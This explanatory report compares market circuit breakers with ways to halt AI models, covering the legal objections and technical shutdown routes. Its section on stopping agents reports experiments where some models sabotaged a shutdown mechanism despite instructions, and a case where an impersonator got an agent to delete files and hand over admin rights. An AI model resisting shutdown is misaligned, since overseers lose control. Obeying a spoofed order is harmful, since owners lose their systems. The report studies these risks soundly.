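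Trading halts across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Smaller falls halt trading for 15 minutes, but only before 3:25 pm, while a 20 per cent fall closes the market at any time of day. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) describes the four halts of March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. On 16 March the halt began one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. About 5,000 trades in options, which are contracts tied to share prices, were still executed during the halts over the four days, and the exchanges cancelled them.

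An SEC suspension is the slowest layer because it needs a human decision. The SEC may suspend a stock if it believes that the public interest and the protection of investors require it, without first warning the company or holding a hearing. In the 1970s it used this power to keep Canadian Javelin's shares off the market for more than a year at a time. The law then limited each suspension to ten days, so the SEC issued a new order whenever the last one ran out, including 37 orders in one series.

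A shareholder challenged the SEC's practice of renewing trading suspensions. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC may not renew a suspension because of the same set of circumstances. The Court called even a ten-day suspension "an awesome power" and noted that Congress had required notice and a chance to be heard for longer measures. The SEC could use the ten days to prepare a longer measure or ask a court for an injunction. If it discovered a separate fraud, it could suspend the stock again.

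### The flash crash of 2010

US share prices dropped about 9 per cent on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and then rebounded. The official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, begins at 2:32 pm, when a mutual fund group started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the extra trades came from other people trying to sell.

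By 2:45:28, less than 1 per cent of the buy orders present at the start of the day remained. CME's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract was back near its earlier level.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. The company had an interest in praising its own system, and we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause. The stock exchanges offer a rough comparison because they had no uniform pause for individual shares. Some shares and funds kept falling after the futures contract had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40.

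The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered that afternoon. Its first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall, which applied only before 2:30 pm, so by the time of the crash only a 20 per cent fall could have halted trading.

SEC staff worked with the exchanges on new rules, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Limit up-limit down later replaced this halt and improved on it by blocking trades at extreme prices, whereas the 2010 rule stopped trading only after the price had moved. In 2012 the SEC also approved the present market-wide thresholds.

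### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new software cost it more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

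Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, engineers looked for the fault while the system stayed connected. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began sending bad orders too. The firm had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

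Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers to maintain controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

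By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. At its average rate of trading, its positions would have passed $2 million in about one second, so a working limit at that level could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Halts based on price were less suitable, since the SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

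More than 14 months after the accident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) announced. During the accident, the only protection was the firm's own controls, which had fallen short of the rule for over a year without the SEC stopping the firm.

### When a halt makes things worse

An investor who expects trading to stop soon has a reason to sell immediately, since bad news might arrive while the market is closed. If many investors do this, the price falls faster towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker, and finds that prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the threshold.

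The researchers then checked their model against trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market moved closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Bad news could explain part of this pattern, because it pushes the market toward the threshold and makes prices volatile. The model gives a reason to think that the threshold adds to the effect, but the data can't fully separate the threshold's effect from that of the news.

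China's circuit breaker, introduced at the start of January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. The market hit both thresholds on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January, when it closed after 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

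The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening. A spokesman for China's securities regulator said it had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). A later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

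The American evidence is less damning. After the March 2020 halts, a working group of exchanges and industry advisers found no magnet effect. The index had kept falling after each 7 per cent halt but never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The closest it came was 12.18 per cent, on 16 March. This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, since an index can be drawn towards a threshold without reaching it. The SEC concluded that the halts had done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence inconclusive on whether they calmed the market. Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have coped without the halts.

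Wider thresholds reduce the number of unnecessary halts. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8 per cent fall, but only if the fall lasts for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). It did so on 28 July 2026. A halt gives investors time to think, but it can't remove the cause of their worry. On 29 July the market again fell by more than 8 per cent, and the exchange imposed its eighth halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

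### Could a hosted AI model have a circuit breaker?

Exchanges can halt trading without asking a judge each time because they wrote the halt rules in advance, the SEC approved them, and brokers accepted them in order to trade. Fast halts also depend on a trigger that everyone can measure, venues that can stop all trading, and halts short enough that people will tolerate a false alarm.

A hosted AI model most resembles an exchange in having a central venue, since its provider could block requests as quickly as CME's software blocks trades. However, users could often take the same request to a rival company's model within a minute. Traders can't get around a regulatory halt this way, because a notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains that stock exchanges must honour one declared by the exchange that lists the stock. No comparable rule makes one AI company stop when another does. The lack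 of such a rule matters a great deal if several models have the same dangerous ability, but little if the problem is a fault in one company's update.

The trigger is the hardest condition to meet, because no single number measures how dangerous a model's behaviour is. Some narrow functions could have a numerical trigger. In the blood-thinner example, the provider could disable the dosing function automatically if an update raised the average dose for the same patients by more than 10 per cent. For AI agents, it could count their attempts to enter computers the customer had not authorised them to use, and cut them off after the first few. But in a single conversation, a model might give someone usable instructions for making a pathogen without changing any average.

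A provider could instead count the requests that its safety filters flag. That count would depend on how strict the filters were, and those on Fable 5 were deliberately strict. An attacker could also send thousands of suspicious prompts to shut the service down for everyone else, which would cost far less than pushing the stock market down by 7 per cent. Any fixed threshold would also need regular revision. The first US circuit breaker, in 1988, was set at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was 12 per cent at the time but only 4.5 per cent by 1996.

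Briefly pausing an AI system is technically easy but often less useful than pausing a stock market. Buyers can return to a market within five seconds, but a faulty model will still be faulty. The pause helps only if the provider uses it to restore an earlier version, disable a function or block an account. It may also be more disruptive, because a hospital may rely on a model at three in the morning, whereas investors are used to stock markets closing every night and weekend. The exchanges could cancel the late options trades, but a provider cannot cancel a dangerous answer that someone has already read.

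AI also mostly lacks rules accepted in advance. A provider can use its customer contracts to reserve the right to interrupt service, which would deal with customers' objections. But no general US rule requires an AI company to stop at a threshold set by someone else, though proposed emergency powers would partly fill that gap. Knight's accident suggests that such a rule would also need regular tests. US exchanges must now take part in industry-wide tests of the market-wide halt, and their members must report any failure to process the test messages.

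An SEC suspension is a closer precedent than a circuit breaker for dangers that can't be measured numerically, because it relies on an official's judgement and ends within ten business days, before a full hearing would usually be possible. That limit can be tight even for a cooperative company. Under it, the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 would have expired shortly before the department lifted them on 30 June.

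## Which legal objections can delay or overturn a halt?

The shareholder who stopped the SEC from renewing its trading suspensions won by showing that Congress had not given the SEC that power. He did not have to prove that the stock was safe. An AI provider could make the same argument against a halt, and could also object on grounds of free speech, due process and, if a state gave the order, federalism. Any of these objections could succeed even if the model is dangerous. Some can keep an order from taking effect, while others usually overturn it after the model has gone offline.

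### Did Congress give the agency this power?

For 40 years, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still largely defer to an agency's findings of fact. A provider challenging a halt would therefore often do better to dispute the agency's authority than its evidence. For example, if the CPSC decided that a chatbot was a "consumer product", a judge would not have to accept that reading.

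Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine is most restrictive when an agency claims a large new power under an old statute. Most ways of shutting down a frontier model under current US law would involve such a claim.

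Courts can block even rules issued under emergency powers. On 5 November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used its emergency authority to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. A federal appeals court suspended the rule the next day, before any employer had to comply. Another appeals court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022, 69 days after OSHA issued it. The Court held that OSHA could regulate workplace hazards but not public health in general.

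The same objection can also succeed too late to matter much. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA, the sanctions statute, does not authorise tariffs. A lower court had reached that conclusion almost nine months earlier, but the government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals. If judges treated an AI halt the same way, the model would stay offline until the provider had won its last appeal.

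An agency is more likely to win when the order resembles its usual work. The same day the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule, it allowed the Department of Health and Human Services to require vaccination at health facilities that receive federal money, because protecting patients was already the department's job. A small halt is also less likely than a large one to raise a major question.

In the blood-thinner example, the FDA may already have the power to order a halt. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360h(e), if it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause death or serious harm, it must order the responsible company to stop distributing the device and tell hospitals to stop using it. The company gets an informal hearing within ten days of the order. The provider might object that its dosing function is not a device, because Congress has exempted some software that lets doctors check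 the basis for a recommendation themselves. That exemption would be hard to claim for a model that cannot reliably show how it arrived at a dose. The provider would have a much better case if the FDA tried to use the same statute to shut down the whole model, including its uses outside medicine.

### Is a halt a restraint on speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Judges are most suspicious of a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens, because nobody can hear the forbidden words and judge them. A provider could argue that a halt is a very broad prior restraint, since it blocks millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones.

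The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The *Times* had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked a federal judge to stop it.

| Date in 1971 | Days since the first order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 0 | A judge in New York grants a TRO |
| 19 June | 4 | The judge refuses a preliminary injunction, but an appeals judge keeps the restraint in place |
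| 23 June | 8 | The appeals court orders further hearings |
| 25 June | 10 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| 26 June | 11 | The justices hear argument |
| 30 June | 15 | The Court rules 6–3 for the *Times* and *The Washington Post* |

The Supreme Court held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The *Times* won unusually quickly, but it still spent 15 days under an unconstitutional order. A provider ordered to take a model offline because of its answers might wait at least as long, unless a judge suspended the order at the start.

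A restraint on technical instructions for a weapon has a better chance of lasting. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case in September, after others had published similar information, and no appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. The injunction was also based on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows such orders. Congress has passed no comparable law for information about pathogens.

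### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

These precedents help a provider only if a model's output counts as speech, which US courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model]" are speech, as Brittain (2025) reported. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech, leaving the question open, but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive information, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

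Conway treated the app as a product, so a court could treat an order to withdraw a defective model much like a recall. The order might also reach beyond the company whose name is on the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had helped integrate its models into the app.

The free-speech group FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway asked the wrong question. It says developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model, so the model's answers carry the developer's message. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) also argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. He warns that otherwise the government would decide which answers a model may give.

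Barthold describes a real danger, because an official with power over a model's answers could suppress criticism of the government. But FIRE's argument is weakest for the outputs most likely to prompt a halt. A developer that has trained its model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes can hardly call such a recipe its own message. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is not expressing anything to that company, even if it writes code to break in.

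Users have a separate claim because the First Amendment also protects their freedom to receive information. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* makes this point about chatbots. The claim doesn't depend on whether a model's output expresses a speaker's views, because a reader can learn from a text without knowing who or what wrote it. Conway's doubts about whether the words are speech may therefore not decide many later cases.

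No appeals court appears to have resolved the disagreement. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the *Garcia* case has settled. The argument has since moved to other lawsuits. In one, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told a federal court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

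### The reason for the halt matters

Even if the output is speech, the government can sometimes stop a service for reasons unrelated to what people say on it. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or face a US ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, but found that Congress had a good reason unrelated to content, which was to keep China from collecting data about TikTok's 170 million American users.

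The justices therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A content-based restriction normally has to pass strict scrutiny, a much harder test that requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. An official who wants to halt a model would do better to cite stolen data or cyberattacks than offensive answers, if that is the real reason for the halt.

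Florida's motion against OpenAI seeks to restrict both the company's conduct and ChatGPT's wording. Stan reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The state also wants to ban ChatGPT from using the first person. Because that ban would limit which words the chatbot may use, OpenAI could object to it on free-speech grounds even if it lost on data collection.

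*TikTok* is only a partial precedent for an emergency halt. Congress had debated the danger for years and gave the company 270 days to respond. An official who acts overnight would have much less evidence on the record, and a judge might ask why a narrower measure would not have worked.

The federal government lost a similar dispute when it acted without a new statute. In August 2020 President Trump ordered restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and the Commerce Department set them to begin on 20 September. A group of users sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the restrictions hours before they were due to take effect. She found serious questions under the First Amendment, partly because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no good substitute for the app. Users of a halted AI model can usually switch to a competitor, which makes their case weaker. The WeChat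 users also had 45 days between the President's order and its start date to reach a judge, and users would not have that time if a halt began immediately.

### Does the provider get a hearing first?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a company's property without due process of law, which normally includes notice and a chance to respond. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same limit to the states. Courts decide how much process is necessary by using the balance from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. They weigh three things:

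- how much the person or company stands to lose
- how likely the official is to make a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of delay

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that officials could stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, because he could have one later and recover any money he was owed.

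The first factor favours an AI provider, which could lose millions of dollars a day and never win back some of its customers. The second depends on how good the evidence is. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic knew more about its safeguards than almost anyone outside the company, so its objections might have exposed a mistake. But the third factor can outweigh both if people might die while officials consider the provider's objections.

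The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before a hearing in such cases. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the FDA had seized 11 shipments of a food supplement because it considered the accompanying booklet misleading. The company wanted a hearing before the seizures, but the Court held that it was enough for a judge to decide at a later hearing whether the FDA had been right. The government's argument would be even stronger against a lethal product, since this case concerned only misleading labelling.

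*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved something closer to an emergency halt. Under a federal mining law, inspectors had to stop a mine at once if they found an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The stop expired after 30 days unless officials held an informal hearing. The Court upheld this arrangement, noting that the law gave inspectors specific standards and operators prompt review.

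A suspension imposed before a full hearing must be followed promptly by one. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled against them because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. An 18-day halt without any hearing, like the one in June 2026, would be open to the same criticism.

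A due process objection is unlikely to keep a dangerous model online for long. If a judge found that an official had acted too hastily, the usual remedy would be a hearing within days, and the halt might continue in the meantime. Officials can also avoid much of the problem by calling the provider with questions before they order a halt. Spending two hours on this would add little risk if the danger had already lasted for weeks, and the answers might show that disabling one function was enough.

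Customers have even less chance of stopping an order this way. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents wanted a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's certification, which would have forced them to move. The Court held that they had no right to one, because the government was acting against the home and affected them only indirectly. The same reasoning would apply to a company that had built its product on a halted model.

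### Can one state halt a nationwide service?

A state can regulate business within its borders, but the Constitution limits how much it can affect the national market. Under preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between states, and the Supreme Court has read it as also implying a limit on state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade.

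The Court interpreted this second limit narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Court upheld the law, holding that a state does not exceed the limit merely because its law has large effects in other states.

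Florida's request to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT is well within what *Ross* allows. Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump’s AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, notes that a court struck down a New York internet law three decades ago because it burdened other states, but argues that geofencing, which lets a company change its service according to a user's location, has greatly weakened that objection. Geofencing would not help with the limits Florida wants on new models. OpenAI cannot train a model everywhere except Florida, so those limits would restrict work in California to protect people in Florida.

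On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). It also told agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that kept such laws.

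The executive order did not itself cancel any state law. Sylvain points out that executive orders do not bind the public and that an agency needs a clear delegation from Congress to displace lawful state regulation. He cites *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Justice Department from using federal drug law to obstruct Oregon's law on assisted dying. A state can therefore use the statutory authority objection to defend its own halt against federal interference, just as a company can use it to challenge a federal halt.

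Congress could preempt state law directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Senate negotiators have a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

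Even if a ban on laws "targeting" model development passed, it might not end a case like Florida's. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state relies on its consumer-protection statute and on older rules about negligence, defective products and public nuisance. None of these was written for AI, so Florida could argue that the ban does not cover them. OpenAI would answer that a court order against developing new models targets development, whatever law it is based on. OpenAI seems to have the better argument about development, and Florida about minors.

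The federal judge who sent Florida's case back to state court found that complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's. This rare doctrine turns a state claim into a federal one, which belongs in federal court. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence before the state judge.

### Secret evidence and compensation

Officials may say they cannot reveal why a model is dangerous without helping an enemy. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to disclose classified information. The ruling came almost 22 months after the order and did not return the wind farms. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court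 relied only on the public record, which suggests that a government with good public evidence can avoid a dispute over secret evidence.

A provider might also claim compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. That claim would not stop a halt, because the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. Payment for a short halt is unlikely, since the Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The risk of a large claim could still make an official hesitate to order a halt.

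### Which objections would cause the longest delay?

The delay below is how much longer a dangerous model could remain online, or how long it could be back online, if an objection succeeds. The figures are estimates because no US court has yet ruled on a challenge to a halt of a frontier model.

| Rank | Objection | Can it stop an order at the start? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statutory authority | Yes, sometimes within a day | Months, or until Congress passes a new law |
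| 2 | Free speech | Yes, if the order targets answers or removes a service without a good substitute | Two weeks to many months |
| 3 | Federalism, against state orders only | Yes, and removal to federal court can delay one even if the objection fails | Three months or more |
| 4 | Due process | Occasionally | Days to a few weeks |
| 5 | Secret evidence | Rarely | Usually none, because the order stays in force |
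| 6 | Compensation | No | None |

The objection that an agency lacks statutory authority ranks first because only Congress can fix that problem. The agency itself can quickly hold a hearing it skipped or narrow an order that restricts too much speech. The free speech objection could rank first if the appeals courts decide that model output has full protection, but it would rank much lower if they follow Conway.

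## Does the system stop once an order is issued?

Someone still has to carry out an order that survives these objections. The provider of a hosted model can comply within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Copies of an open-weight model may never stop running, and a provider abroad may ignore the order. Even a provider that complies can do harm by stopping the model too abruptly, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it.

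### Switching off a hosted model

The provider first sets its servers to refuse new requests to the model. It then revokes the keys and login tokens that let customers' software connect, and ends any jobs still running. It also has to notify the cloud companies that resell the model, since their customers may never deal with the provider directly. Finally, it tests whether any route to the model still works and tells the authority when the last one closed.

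*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls over models in use, found that four vendors offer only partial documented procedures of this kind. Google's cloud service, for example, has special terms for revoking access to certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

A provider does not control copies of its model that someone else runs. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had a reason to stress how little control it had. But if the statement is accurate, an order addressed only to Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon's copies.

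### Stopping agents

An AI agent combines a model with a program that carries out the model's requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that when a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent. Different companies usually control them, and interrupting the agent at any one of them does not stop everything.

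| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already given |
| Access to tools and accounts | Business using the agent | Attempts through another tool |
| The agent's server | That business or its cloud company | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The agent's program and requests already sent |
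| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips that companies already own |
| Electricity | Data centre or utility | Effects on other systems |

An agent may have started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one agent's authority also cancels the credentials of every agent below it. The system would log the legal order and the technical stop as separate, timestamped events, so that anyone could calculate how long compliance took.

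Telling an agent to stop is unreliable. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial and do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Revoking credentials is safer because the email service or database then refuses the agent's requests, whatever the model writes. Revocation can still fail if the agent has obtained other credentials.

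Agents can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and persuaded an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Providers therefore need a way to check that an order is genuine. The check takes minutes if the provider and the authority have agreed on contacts beforehand.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was usually the technical means in cases involving agents, and legal authority in cases of economic or informational harm. A new legal power would therefore do little about an agent whose operator hasn't built a way to stop it.

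### Is it better to stop one agent or one customer?

Anthropic wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October 2026 about possible AI safety laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that the company accepted the need for all leading developers to have a quick way to turn off their models. However, it warned that requiring "kill switches" for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* that Anthropic considered disabling one agent or cutting off one customer more effective. OpenAI's letter supported shutdown controls.

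Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer cutting off a customer to closing a model, because it loses less revenue, but the preference is still right in many cases. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, locking one man's account dealt with the immediate danger without interrupting anyone else's service. Cutting off one customer doesn't work if the provider can't tell which customer is responsible, or if an attacker opens new accounts faster than the provider closes them. It also can't fix a fault in the model itself. In the blood-thinner example, every hospital is using the model properly, so the provider has to disable the dosing function for all of them.

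### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The Chinese company Moonshot publicly released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If a government had ordered a halt on 5 December, people could already have been copying the weights for a month. Nobody has a list of the copies, and each can run without contacting Moonshot.

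*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers who release their weights cannot in practice shut down the systems other people build with them. The same applies to a hosted model if someone leaks its weights.

An order can still make an open-weight model harder to get and use:

- **Download sites.** A site such as Hugging Face can remove the file, though people may upload it again elsewhere. None of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed is aimed at these sites, so an authority would have to rely on more general law.
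- **Commercial providers.** The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many customers pay a cloud company to run them. An order to a few such companies could probably end much of the ordinary business use in one country.
- **Later versions.** An authority with power over the developer can forbid it to publish an improved model, so the existing copies gradually become outdated.

Cloud companies can also cut off access to their hardware during an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests this for a model that is spreading without human control, because the model needs computers to run on. The cutoff would not affect someone who owns suitable hardware.

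Because these measures are incomplete, Maldonado argues that the best time to intervene is before a model is published. Moonshot did so with Kimi by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Unlike a filter on the developer's servers, the change is present in every copy, but the model kept most of its hacking ability.

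### Providers abroad

A court or regulator can pressure a foreign provider that has staff, money or many customers in the country. If the provider has none of these, the authority may have to order local companies to block the service. An internet service provider can refuse to look up the website's network address, or it can drop all traffic to that address. Users can get around the first method by choosing another lookup service, and around both with a VPN. Dropping traffic can also cut off unrelated websites on the same servers.

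Brazil's dispute with X in 2024 shows that blocking a service can push its provider to comply even if the block doesn't cut off all access. X had closed its Brazilian office while resisting court orders to suspend accounts, and on 30 August a Supreme Court justice ordered internet providers to block the network. On 18 September many Brazilians could use it again because X had changed how it routed its traffic. The justice imposed a fine of 5 million reais (about $900,000) a day. X then appointed a legal representative and paid its fines, and the court allowed it back on 8 October, 39 days after the block began. The block put pressure on X because X wanted to keep its Brazilian users, and it would have had less effect on a provider with little business there.

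### What users lose

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when it went offline. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports.

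The shutdown also interrupted work that might have prevented cyberattacks. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, said many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought the restriction gave them less time to prepare before attackers could make full use of frontier AI.

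Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers may conclude they should not depend on American AI at all. Maldonado expects cautious buyers to split their work among several suppliers. She rightly treats this as a drawback, but it would also make the next halt less dangerous.

The simplest protection is a fallback, another system that takes over when the first one stops. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available in June. A customer whose software could switch to one of them automatically might have lost only a few seconds, while one whose software worked only with Fable would have had to change and retest it, which could take a hospital days.

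An older version is a good fallback in the blood-thinner example because an update introduced the fault. If the older version might have the same fault, the provider has to withdraw it too, and staff must do the work themselves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends designing every deployment so that no dependency on the model prevents a safe shutdown.

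Depending on the danger, a provider can also keep the model running for essential customers while it cuts off everyone else. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers this but decides against it because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

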